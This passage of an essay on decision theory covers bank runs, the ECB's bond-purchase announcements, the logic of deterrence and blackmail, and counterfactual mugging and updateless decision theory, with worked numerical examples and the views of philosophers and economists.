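But depositors could now all withdraw after a year, when the bank would owe them $120,000 and its projects would raise only $100,000. If they all do, the bank can pay 83 of them in full before it runs out of money. A depositor who doesn't need her money should wait if she expects fewer than two-thirds of depositors to withdraw, and should withdraw too if she expects more. A quiet year and a run are therefore both equilibria, since depositors will choose either one if they expect each other to. Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything could shift those expectations,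 so a run can destroy a healthy bank.

The bank could announce that it will stop paying out after the 25th withdrawal. Patient depositors would then know that their $1,867 was safe and would have no reason to run. This works well only if the bank knows how many people will need their money, because if 30 do, five of them will be unable to withdraw it.

Deposit insurance avoids that problem. If the government guarantees at least $1,300 to anyone who waits, a patient depositor should wait whatever the others do. All the patient depositors then leave their money in the bank, which pays them $1,867 each, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig consider a government the natural insurer because it can raise money through taxes. A guarantor with no money would not reassure anyone, so the government must be able to pay even though it ends up spending nothing.

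### What the announcements did to Italian and Spanish yields

A heavily indebted government is in a similar position to the bank, because it usually repays old bonds by selling new ones. If investors expect a country to leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency, they demand a higher yield, which is the annual return on a bond at its current price. Cœuré (2013), who was on the ECB's Executive Board, described in *Outright Monetary Transactions, one year on* how this fear could cause the exit investors expected by making borrowing too expensive for the country to stay. In July 2012 Spain's two-year yield averaged about 5 percentage points more than Germany's, and Italy's about 4 points more. Cœuré argued that neither economy had worsened enough in a year to explain the rise.

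Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, estimated how much the ECB's promise reduced yields. They used daily data from January 2007 to February 2013 and looked for unusual changes around three announcements: Draghi's speech, a press conference on 2 August and the September decision. They measured changes on the day of each announcement and the day after. Other news could also have moved yields on those days, so they repeated the calculation with controls for surprises in 151 kinds of economic release, measuring each surprise as the gap between the published figure and the forecast.

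| Country | Change in two-year yield (percentage points) | Two-year yield, with controls | Ten-year yield, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −1.99 | −1.75 | −0.69 |
| Spain | −2.34 | −2.09 | −0.97 |
| Germany | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.23 |
| France | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Yields fell most on the short-term bonds that the ECB had offered to buy, which suggests that investors were responding to the offer. Just over half of the fall in two-year yields came in the two days after Draghi's speech began to circulate, before there was a programme. The details published in September lowered two-year yields by only about another quarter of a percentage point, probably because investors had already guessed most of the details.

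The size of the estimate depends on how many days count. On the announcement days alone, the two-year yields fell by only about one percentage point. Over five days for each announcement, Altavilla and colleagues found a fall of 1.9 points in Italy and 2.9 in Spain. They found no rebound within the five days, though that is a short time to look for one. Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB, so they were assessing their employer's policy.

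They then used a statistical model of the four economies to estimate the effects of the fall in two-year yields if it lasted three years. In the model, output after three years was 1.5% higher in Italy and 2% higher in Spain than it would otherwise have been, with about an 80% probability that each effect was positive. These estimates depend on the assumption that yields stayed down because of the announcements.

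Critics worried about moral hazard, since a government that can count on the ECB has less reason to put its finances in order. Cœuré replied that governments would do almost anything to avoid needing a rescue programme, because they lose control of their economic policy under one. If he is right, the conditions attached to a programme also work mainly by making governments avoid needing one.

Opponents also challenged the programme in court. The European Court of Justice approved it in June 2015, but ruled out purchases that would make investors certain they could resell newly issued bonds to the ECB. The promise therefore had to be believable enough to calm investors, but not so reliable that it amounted to lending directly to governments.

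The ECB might have had reason to keep its promise to buy bonds even if yields had kept rising. Cœuré acknowledged that the central banks of the euro area would have to share the loss if a country defaulted. But if panic was the only problem, the ECB would be buying, at low prices, bonds that would later pay in full, so keeping the promise could be profitable or at least serve the ECB's purposes. Carrying out a threat to retaliate usually has no such benefit.

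### The arithmetic of retaliation

Let p₀ be the chance of an attack if the defender would not retaliate, and p₁ the chance if she would. Let L be what she loses in an attack and C what retaliating costs her. Retaliation is the better policy if

p₁(L + C) < p₀L.

Suppose a threat to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%. An attack causes a loss of 100, and retaliating adds another 300. With a policy of retaliating, the expected loss is 1% of 400, or 4. Without it, the expected loss is 10% of 100, or 10.

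The direct effect, as defined earlier, is 0.1 × −300, a loss of 30. The indirect effect is a gain of 36, because an attack that would now lose her 400 is nine percentage points less likely. On net, she is 6 better off. All of the benefit comes from preventing attacks, and she is worse off only if one still happens.

After that attack, she has already lost the 100. If nobody else is watching and no further attack is likely, retaliating loses her another 300 and gains her nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT would not retaliate, just as they would not pay the traveller's reward. Followers of UDT and FDT would retaliate if the attacker had acted on a forecast of their policy.

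The threat is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an attack, p₁, below 2.5%, and that chance is very hard to measure. Suppose the figures are yearly. If p₁ is 1%, the chance of thirty years without an attack is 74%. If p₁ is 3%, the threat is worse than no threat, with an expected loss of 12 a year, but the chance of thirty years without an attack is still 40%. Thirty peaceful years should therefore less than double the odds that p₁ is 1% rather than 3%. Comparing them with the years before the threat would help, but only if little else had changed.

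### Kavka's paradoxes

In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which the only way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate against a largely innocent population. The intention will very probably deter the attack. If deterrence fails, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many people and save nobody.

Kavka argued that it may be right to intend to retaliate if attacked, even though it would be wrong to retaliate. He also argued that a rational and morally good person couldn't form this intention, because she knows that after an attack she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, just as Parfit's traveller couldn't decide in the desert to pay. Kavka concluded that she might have to try to corrupt herself, for instance by teaching herself to hate the enemy until she really would retaliate.

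Gregory Kavka's later "toxin puzzle" removes the moral difficulty. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make her ill for a day. He will pay in the morning, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, so drinking will only make her ill. If she realises this tonight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink, even though she has an excellent reason to form the intention.

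She could build a machine that launches automatically and that she can't switch off, so that she wouldn't need to intend to retaliate. But the machine could launch by mistake. In the numerical example, a 2% chance of a mistaken launch, with a loss of 300, would add 6 to the expected loss and cancel the threat's whole advantage.

### Gauthier's argument and Lewis's reply

David Gauthier, another philosopher, argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. A defender who adopts it accepts a 1% chance of being attacked and losing 400 because the alternative is a 10% chance of losing 100. She has already allowed for an attack, so being attacked doesn't show that she made a mistake. Gauthier thought the person reasoning badly is the one who adopts the policy for its benefits and then abandons it once she is attacked.

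David Lewis replied that whether to form the intention to retaliate and whether to retaliate are separate questions, a distinction much like the one Parfit draws for the traveller. Each answer depends on the effects of that choice alone, so it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out.

He also doubted that real nuclear deterrence needed such an intention. An enemy can't be sure what angry or confused people with nuclear weapons will do after an attack, whatever they intend beforehand, and that uncertainty may be enough to deter him. In the numerical example, suppose the weapons alone reduce the chance of an attack to 2%, and the defender wouldn't use them if attacked. Her expected loss is then 2, compared with 4 if she would retaliate. This argument doesn't apply to Kavka's case, because Kavka stipulates that only a sincere intention will deter the attack, but it may describe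 the Cold War better.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about failed threats. He now asked whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. The traveller's promise passes this test, because paying the reward and being at home is better than spending the night in the desert. The threat fails it once the attack has come, because a defender who retaliates loses 400, while one who never made the threat and suffered the same attack loses only 100.

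This explains why keeping a promise to a rescuer seems more reasonable than carrying out pointless revenge. But it also means a rational defender can't make the threat sincerely, so she gives up a policy that would reduce her expected loss from 10 to 4. A follower of UDT would object that the test compares the two policies only in cases where the attack happened, even though the threat was meant to make those cases rare.

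### Selten and the twenty towns

Reinhard Selten, the economist who introduced subgame perfection in 1965, would rule out the threat from the start. The following table shows a simplified version of the conflict in which the attacker either attacks or holds back. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| Defender's policy | Attacker attacks | Attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
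| Retaliate if attacked | −400, −200 | 0, 0 |
| Don't retaliate | −100, 50 | 0, 0 |

The game has two obvious equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In the first, the defender would retaliate if attacked, so the attacker holds back. In the second, she would not retaliate, so he attacks. The first is not subgame perfect, because a rational defender who had just been attacked would accept −100 rather than retaliate and get −400. If the attacker knows that she is rational, he attacks, and she does worse than a defender with a reputation for vindictiveness.

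A natural defence of retaliation is that it may deter other potential attackers who are watching. Selten tested that idea in 1978 with a hypothetical chain that has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 in a town if the rival stays out, 2 if they share the market and nothing if the chain starts a price war. Fighting the first few rivals seems sensible because it should frighten off the rest.

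But in the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter. Fighting in the nineteenth town can't deter him, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so the chain never fights and every rival enters. Selten found no flaw in the argument, but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight the early rivals anyway.

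In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty can change the result. If the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by fighting early, because sharing the market would reveal that it is ordinary. The rivals then stay out as long as enough towns remain. Retaliation therefore has a causal benefit even after the first threat has failed, so a follower of CDT can retaliate.

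### Trembling hands and weak dominance

If the attacker in the table is certain to hold back, the defender gets 0 with either policy. The two policies differ only in a situation that never arises, so she has no reason to prefer either on the basis of expected utility.

Selten proposed a way to choose between such strategies in 1975. He imagined that each player's hand might tremble, so that every possible move has some chance of happening by mistake. Suppose the attacker means to hold back but attacks by mistake with probability ε. The defender then expects to lose 400ε if her policy is to retaliate and 100ε if it is not, so not retaliating is better however small ε is. The deterrence equilibrium is therefore not "trembling-hand perfect", which requires each player's strategy to remain a best reply to some pattern of mistakes as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero.

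Weak dominance gives the same answer without probabilities. One strategy weakly dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other player does and better in at least one case. In the table, not retaliating is better if the attacker attacks and equally good if he holds back. In two-player games, an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

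Unlike a threshold, both methods let an unlikely situation decide between options that are otherwise equally good, such as the hospital's two equally priced generators.

The methods are less decisive when strategies differ in two situations that never arise. Suppose one defence plan works better against a mistaken attack by land and another against a mistaken attack by sea. Neither plan dominates the other, so the choice depends on which mistake is more likely. Selten's definition permits any pattern of mistakes. In 1978 Roger Myerson proposed assuming that players are much less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more. This settles some of these cases, but the defender has to know how much each mistake would hurt the attacker.

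Both methods compare the defender's policies while holding the attacker's choice fixed, which is a more important limitation for deterrence. That is reasonable if he chooses without learning anything about her policy. But if she can bind herself publicly before he moves, her policy determines his choice. He holds back if she is bound to retaliate, which gives her 0, and attacks if she isn't, which gives her −100. Retaliation is therefore the best commitment she can make, even though it is weakly dominated in the table.

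The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also holds the predictor's choice fixed, but the participant there cannot commit herself beforehand. Because the defender in this version has that option, followers of CDT and UDT agree that she should commit to retaliating.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

The target of a threat can also have a policy that makes such threats rare. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would cost his victim $1,000 if he published it, and he demands $100 to keep quiet. Making the threat costs him $5 in time and trouble, so he makes it only if he expects her to pay.

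A follower of CDT or EDT who believes that the blackmailer will publish pays when the demand arrives, because paying $100 is better than losing $1,000. But that makes her worth threatening. If the blackmailer can tell that she would refuse, he leaves her alone. Even a follower of CDT would therefore want to commit to refusing before the blackmailer has judged whether she would pay.

How well this works depends on q, the chance that he forecasts her policy correctly. If her policy is to pay, he threatens her with probability q and she loses $100. If it is to refuse, he threatens her with probability 1 − q and she loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy if q is above about 91%. If he is right 99% of the time, payers lose $99 on average and refusers lose $10. If he is right only 80% of the time, payers lose $80 and refusers lose $200. A follower of UDT therefore doesn't refuse every blackmailer,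 because a blackmailer who forecasts badly will threaten her too often even if her policy is to refuse.

The blackmailer also has a commitment problem, because once his victim has refused, publishing the secret gains him nothing and may expose him to the police. By Selten's test his threat isn't credible either, so she should pay only if she thinks he has some reason to carry it out or would do so without one. Each would like to commit visibly before the other does, since she would then have reason to pay if he were bound to publish on refusal, and he would have no reason to threaten her if she were bound to refuse. If both commit without noticing that the other has, he publishes, and both are worse off than if neither had committed.

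Refusing to give in to threats makes them rare only when people make them because they expect the target to give in. Some people who favour refusing want to apply the policy widely, and argue that punishment wouldn't deter a population of sufficiently intelligent people. But a government has a reason to jail someone for not paying taxes even if it knows she will never give in, because millions of other taxpayers are watching, so her refusal won't stop it from prosecuting her.

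### Giving in some of the time

A victim who always refuses loses the full $1,000 whenever a threat reaches her by mistake. Some followers of FDT have proposed that she give in with a probability just low enough to make threats unprofitable.

Suppose that publishing the secret would cost the blackmailer $20, and that he would do it if she refused. If she gives in with probability g, his expected profit from threatening her is

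100g − 20(1 − g) − 5.

The blackmailer's expected profit is negative as long as g, the probability that she gives in, is below about 21%. She could therefore give in 20% of the time, perhaps by rolling a ten-sided die and paying on a one or a two. A blackmailer who understood her policy would expect to lose $1 by threatening her. If he misjudges her and threatens her anyway, she loses $820 on average, instead of the $1,000 she would lose if she never gave in. If that happens once in 100 times, her overall expected loss falls from $10 to $8.20.

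The policy saves little and leaves little room for error. If publishing would actually cost the blackmailer nothing, she can safely give in at most 5% of the time. If she gave in 20% of the time, he would make an average profit of $15 and threaten her whenever he judged her correctly, and her expected loss would be about $812. A victim who isn't sure of the blackmailer's costs should give in much less often than the formula suggests, or never.

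Someone making a threat can use chance in the same way, as the economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960. In the table above, the attacker gains 50 if the defender doesn't retaliate and loses 200 if she does, so a 21% chance of retaliation is enough to make attacking unprofitable. If that keeps the chance of an attack at 1%, the defender's expected loss is 1% of 163, or 1.63, compared with 4 if she always retaliates. If an attack does happen, there is a 79% chance that she won't have to do anything terrible.

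Supporters of partial refusal often illustrate it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks an equal split is fair and the first offers her $4, keeping $6. If she accepts with a probability just under five-sixths, he gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would do better to offer half. She still accepts most of the time, which wastes much less money than always refusing.

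The waste grows if the players sincerely disagree about what is fair. If each thinks they deserve $8, the first player offers $2 and the second accepts just under a quarter of the time, so they lose the whole $10 in about three games out of four. The second player could revise her idea of fairness when so many deals fail, but then a stubborn opponent could exploit her by continuing to make low offers. In more complicated negotiations, where people may disagree about what each side contributes, refusing unfair offers only some of the time could waste almost as much as always refusing them.

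The blackmailer's victim also has to follow her die roll after the demand arrives. If she rolls a seven, refusing costs her $900 more than paying would, and her policy has already failed to prevent the threat.

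## Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

The blackmailer's victim could choose her policy before the threat arrived, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes someone who hears about a gamble only after she has lost it. Omega, the idealised predictor, tells her that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, and he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. She knows that Omega is honest and can work out what she would do in situations that never arise. Her answer will affect only whether she loses the $100, and she will never meet him again.

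Nesov ruled out two easy reasons to pay. The player knew nothing about the game before the toss, so she had no chance to sign a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to pay. She also can't tell herself that another version of her collected the prize. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, but Nesov assumed that the coin landed tails in almost all of them.

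Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. Followers of CDT and EDT therefore refuse, while a follower of UDT pays.

If R is the situation in which Omega asks for the money, the direct effect of a policy of paying is a loss of $50 and the indirect effect is a gain of $5,000. The whole gain occurs outside R, in a world where nobody asks the agent for anything, whereas a traveller who pays his rescuer is already alive and at home when he pays.

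The coin doesn't have to be fair. If h is the chance of heads, a policy of paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above 1/101.

| Chance of heads | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | $9,989.90 |
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 2% | $102 |
| 1/101 (about 0.99%) | $0 |
| 0.1% | −$89.90 |

If the chance of the prize is 2%, she will almost certainly have to pay, but that small chance still makes the policy worth having. If the chance is 99.9%, she will rarely have to pay, and paying costs her only 10 cents on average.

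Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor either. Paying is the better policy as long as the probability that he predicts her correctly is above 50.5%.

### UDT as a rule for choosing policies

Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, a few months after Nesov's post. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), write its rule as a formula. An agent should follow the policy σ that maximises

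U(σ) = Σₒ p(σ → o)·u(o).

Here o is a possible outcome, u(o) is its utility, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent's policy is σ. The probabilities come from the agent's prior, which it held before it saw the evidence.

If utility equals dollars, "pay if asked" leads to $10,000 with probability 0.5 and to −$100 with probability 0.5, so U is 4,950. "Refuse if asked" leads to $0 with certainty, so U is 0. An agent that updated on seeing tails would use the probabilities given tails, so U would be −100 for paying and 0 for refusing.

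A follower of UDT still knows how the coin landed. If someone offers her a bet on it after she has seen tails, she bets on tails, because a policy of betting on whichever side she sees wins in both branches. Her observation determines which part of her policy she carries out, but it doesn't change the weights she used to choose the policy.

Dai's first version of the theory chose the best act for each observation separately. He then found a case it couldn't handle. Omega makes two copies of an agent, numbers them 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently. Neither choice is better for copy 1 considered alone, and two copies that reason identically may both choose A. Dai's later version compares whole policies, so it can select "A if I am copy 1, B if I am copy 2".

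### What she would have agreed to

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that she would have committed to paying if Omega had explained the game before the toss. Supporters of paying conclude that she should act as if she had done so. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y happens.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's point about binding in Newcomb's problem also applies here. Someone who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. It may be well worth becoming such an automaton, but that doesn't determine what someone who still has a choice should do.

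Another commenter tried to make paying feel natural with a story about a neighbour. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left when its van reaches her house. She is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her, and it loses. The commenters who replied thought she should pay him back, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But she also has another reason to repay him, since she will see him again and wants him to do the same next time. The story also leaves out Omega's condition, because Bob might have given her the prize even if he had known she wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket.

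The idea of binding applies more strongly to an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule. Suppose a machine follows CDT and expects to meet Omega many times. A rule of paying would earn it an average of $4,950 per meeting, so it replaces its present rule with that one. Supporters of UDT think a theory must be flawed if its own followers would abandon it.

But the machine gains from rewriting its rule only if Omega hasn't made its prediction yet. Once a coin has landed tails, rewriting the rule to cover that toss costs $100 and earns nothing. A machine that followed CDT would therefore commit to paying in future games but refuse to pay in the present one, which is the only game in Nesov's problem. A defender of UDT can reply that an agent that thinks about such games in advance will have changed its rule before it first meets Omega. That is a good reason to think about them early, but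 it doesn't help an agent that hasn't done so.

The puzzle behind this argument is why an earlier self would want to overrule a later self who knows more. In one exchange, a critic of UDT answered that the later self's knowledge also changes her incentives. The two selves can therefore disagree without either making a mistake, like the shop owner before and after the machine broke.

A follower of CDT could pay because she may be a simulation, which is the reason Neal gave for taking one box against a near-perfect predictor. Omega might run a simulation of her after heads to find out what she would do after tails. Let s be the probability that she is the simulation. If she cares about the person outside it as much as herself, paying is worth 10,000s − 100(1 − s), which is positive if s is above 1/101, the same threshold as before. But this reason depends on the chance that the coin really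 landed heads, so it doesn't apply if she is sure that she isn't a simulation.

She might also pay because she is unsure which decision theory is right. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that UDT is right, and values a policy of paying at $4,950 in that case, then paying is worth 0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100, or $1. This may be sensible advice for someone who has just met Omega, but it combines a value calculated before the coin toss with a loss calculated after it, and it doesn't settle whether UDT is right.

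### A game in which payers win on either toss

Chris Leong and another forum writer independently came up with a symmetrical version, the **counterfactual prisoner's dilemma**. Omega tosses a coin, tells the player how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. He then gives her $10,000 if he predicts she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
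|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

A player who always pays ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands. But if she treats what she would have done had the coin landed the other way as fixed, and asks only what is best given how it did land, refusing always saves her $100. Leong concluded that we should judge whole policies, and that once we do, paying is the natural choice in Nesov's game too.

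A critic replied that the player can have an ordinary reason to pay. If she pays after heads, she is probably someone who would also have paid after tails, and Omega will have predicted it. A follower of EDT therefore pays if doing so makes it more than one percentage point likelier that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. She expects to receive the money herself, as in Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's game she expects no money, so she refuses.

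Leong accepted that paying in his game doesn't commit anyone to paying in Nesov's. He suggested charging $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that a player who paid after one result might not pay after the other. This seems to make little difference. Almost anyone willing to give up $100 for a $10,000 prize would also give up $200, so a player's payment is still strong evidence of what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

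The game refutes the claim that someone who knows how the coin landed can ignore everything about the other outcome, because what she would have done in that outcome can affect how much money she gets in this one. But paying in Nesov's game is justified only if the money she would have received in the other outcome matters too.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory for AI, draws a similar line in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, the person who acts on the earlier policy also gets the benefit. In mixed-upside cases, which include Nesov's, the benefit goes to other possible selves that she no longer believes in, and whether the policy has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. Demski thinks it quite possible to construct a decision theory that secures the benefit in all-upside cases but not in mixed-upside ones. Someone who followed such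 a theory could take one box in Newcomb's problem, always pay in Leong's game and still refuse Omega's request for $100.

### Losing money in the only world there is

The simplest objection to paying is that the player never agreed to anything, so she breaks no promise by refusing. This objection is not enough by itself, because a participant in Newcomb's problem never agreed to anything either, and many people think she should take one box. But the Newcomb participant finds $1 million in the box if she acts as if she had bound herself, whereas the player in Nesov's game loses $100 by doing so.

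Yudkowsky has argued for taking one box because rational agents should win, whatever style of reasoning that requires. Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning. Suppose 1,000 people each play once and half of them see heads. In total, they gain $4.95 million if they are all payers and nothing if they are all refusers. But a refuser who sees tails ends up $100 better off than a payer who sees tails.

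The 999 borrowers who took Loan B and had no accident could make a similar complaint, but they agreed to the price before they knew whether they would have one. Omega asks for payment only after the person has learned that the coin toss went the other way. If the bank had to collect the $11 after the borrowers knew they had avoided an accident, with no contract and no court, it would get nothing from those who followed CDT or EDT, and it couldn't afford to offer them the clause.

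This comparison shows why people would want to be able to trust each other to pay in such cases. It gives the player a reason to pay only if she still cares about the heads branch. Some defenders of UDT treat the prior probabilities as measuring how much an agent cares about each branch. On this view, learning which branch she is in gives her no reason to change those probabilities. That makes paying consistent, but someone who cares only about the actual world can refuse to pay without contradicting herself.

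Higher stakes make the difference harder to ignore. Suppose Omega would have saved her life if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and he asks to cut off her hand. Before the toss, she might gladly have accepted a 50% chance of each outcome. Now UDT requires her to let him do it, even though nobody who exists will benefit. A reader who would pay the $100 but refuse to lose a hand probably doesn't accept UDT's reason for paying.

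### Hammond, Machina and McClennen

Economists were arguing about unreached branches long before Nesov's post. In 1988 Peter Hammond studied decision trees, diagrams that show an agent's choices and chance events in order. He argued that at any point in a tree, only the consequences the agent can still reach matter, so she should choose as she would if the tree had started there. From this principle and a few others, he derived expected utility theory, including the independence rule, which an agent with a probability threshold breaks.

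In a tree of the kind Hammond studied, an agent who maximises expected utility has no conflict between her plan and her later choices. Suppose that she will do a after heads and b after tails. Her plan is worth

0.5·u(heads, a) + 0.5·u(tails, b),

so she can make the plan as good as possible by choosing the best act on each side separately. In Nesov's game, the first term is u(heads, b), because what she gets after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. The best b for the plan is to pay, even though refusing is better once the coin has landed tails. Hammond's trees don't allow for this kind of connection, so his principle needs a further defence when there is a predictor.

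In 1989, Mark Machina defended people whose preferences break the independence rule against arguments like Hammond's. In his example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her daughter Abigail and her son Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Expected utility theory rules out this preference, because a toss between two equally good results can't be better than either.

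Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. If branches that didn't happen are irrelevant, he seems to be right. But the loser of the next toss could make the same demand, so their mother might never hand over the treat. Machina thought any mother would tell Benjamin that he had had his chance. For Machina, the risk of losing that Benjamin has already borne is a good reason not to toss again.

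A defender of Hammond can include how the treat was allocated in the description of the consequences. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different result from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the mother may prefer the first. If she does, she can refuse a second toss while considering only what is still ahead. But if any fact about the past can become part of a consequence, Hammond's principle hardly rules anything out.

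The mother's case is weaker support for paying Omega than it first seems. Benjamin's chance was real, and he had it in the same world in which she gives Abigail the treat. She also tossed the coin because she cared about fairness, whereas Nesov's player only wants money. A reasonable person can care about an unrealised chance but may still not think it is worth $100.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He contrasted a resolute agent with a sophisticated one, who predicts what she will want later and chooses only among plans she expects to carry out. Suppose both hear about Omega's game before the toss, and someone offers to sell them a contract for $50 that binds them to pay after tails. The sophisticated agent buys it because she knows she wouldn't pay otherwise. The resolute agent saves the $50 because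 she can decide to pay and then do so. McClennen argued that an agent who can do this is better off by her own standards, and that it is therefore rational to let an earlier plan guide a later choice.

Nesov's player, however, hadn't made a plan to be resolute about. UDT goes further than McClennen by requiring her to carry out the plan she would have made. A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that such behaviour seems less strange as cooperation with one's past self than as a requirement of decision theory. That describes McClennen's agent well, but Nesov's player would be cooperating with a past self who had never heard of Omega and had asked nothing of her. She would also fail Gauthier's later test, since paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had the policy.

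### Which earlier self

If she does defer to an earlier self, she has to know which one, because the formula for U(σ) needs a prior. Meacham's cohesive decision theory uses her prior from the beginning of her life. If she uses her prior from this morning instead, and she read about the toss in yesterday's newspaper, that prior already gives tails a probability of 1 and she refuses to pay.

An agent judging the policy from an even earlier point doesn't know which being it will meet, either. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally reliable being who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let n be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − n the chance of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − n) on average and refusing is worth $10,000n, so paying is the better policy only if n is below about 33%.

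Other commenters replied that someone who has met Omega has no evidence that No-mega exists and should ignore No-mega. An agent that updates would reason this way. But if an agent uses a prior from before she had heard of either of them, meeting Omega doesn't change the weights she gives them. Her choice depends on how likely each seemed when she had no reason to expect either.

### A coin made of mathematics

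Omega could also replace the coin with a mathematical fact she doesn't know. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a forum post, uses the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100, and if it is odd, he gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid.

The post's argument for paying concerns a machine that has to write a program to play the game on its behalf. The machine doesn't have time to calculate the digit, but the program will. The machine only has to decide whether the program should pay, which is like deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the machine considers odd and even equally likely, it writes a program that pays. The program will then pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even, so from its point of view it is paying for the sake of a world in which something like 2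 + 2 = 5 is true.

With an ordinary coin, the other result was possible. One objection is that the game makes no sense with a digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the program would do after correctly verifying that it is even, but no correct calculation could show that an odd digit is even. One reply is that Omega could compare proofs, and treat the program as a payer if "the digit is even, so the program pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the program refuses". This works only if facts about the program are easier to prove than facts about the digit. With 2 + 2, the machine would have had the answer before writing the program, and so no reason to make it pay.

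She might also suspect that Omega picked a digit he already knew to be even. Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked with Demski on these problems, notes that Omega could avoid this suspicion by asking her for a random number before she knows what game they will play.

If UDT covers mathematical ignorance, an agent may have to keep acting on guesses it made before doing any mathematics. If UDT doesn't cover it, agents will want to rewrite themselves before calculating a digit, just as they wanted to before a coin toss. Both options seem unattractive, and agents that follow UDT need to choose between them before they learn much.

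### Lizard worlds

Demski, who has defended paying in Nesov's game, has also argued that a broad prior can stop a follower of UDT from learning. He imagines an agent that starts out thinking it is equally likely to live on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards give a large reward to any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. The agent then finds itself on Earth and meets Omega. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses, and it keeps refusing however long it lives on Earth.

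The prior probability of the lizards doesn't have to be 50%. If it is one in a million, a reward above about $4.95 billion has the same effect. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings needs to start with a broad prior, which will include many strange worlds with enormous rewards. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging again, but it arises even if no stranger appears.

Ordinary agents have a related problem. Someone might avoid apples all her life because she thinks a god may reward her for it after death. But that reward would have to be in her own future, so she can ignore it if she becomes certain that no such god exists. A follower of UDT can be certain that she isn't in the lizards' world and still act to please them. Another reply is that for every world with lizards who reward refusing to pay, there may be one with lizards who reward paying. Demski concedes that some of the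 influence will cancel out, but doubts that all of it will.

Demski also describes an Omega who comes back every week, asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says he would have brought $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. U(σ) favours paying every time. After fifty years, someone who always pays has paid $260,000, and Demski expects that many people who paid happily at first would by then feel foolish. Several commenters said they would still think it a good deal.

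One of Demski's suggestions is that the two branches should bargain. Suppose an agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. If she pays n times, she ends up with 500 − 100n dollars after tails and 500 + 10,000n after heads. Demski chooses the n that maximizes the product of the two amounts, which is 2. Maximizing the product also maximizes the sum of the logarithms, so a follower of UDT would make the same choice if she valued money by its logarithm, as Bernoulli proposed. The example is a good argument for caution about losing everything, but it gives no reason to stop treating both sides of the coin as equally likely.

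### Revising the prior

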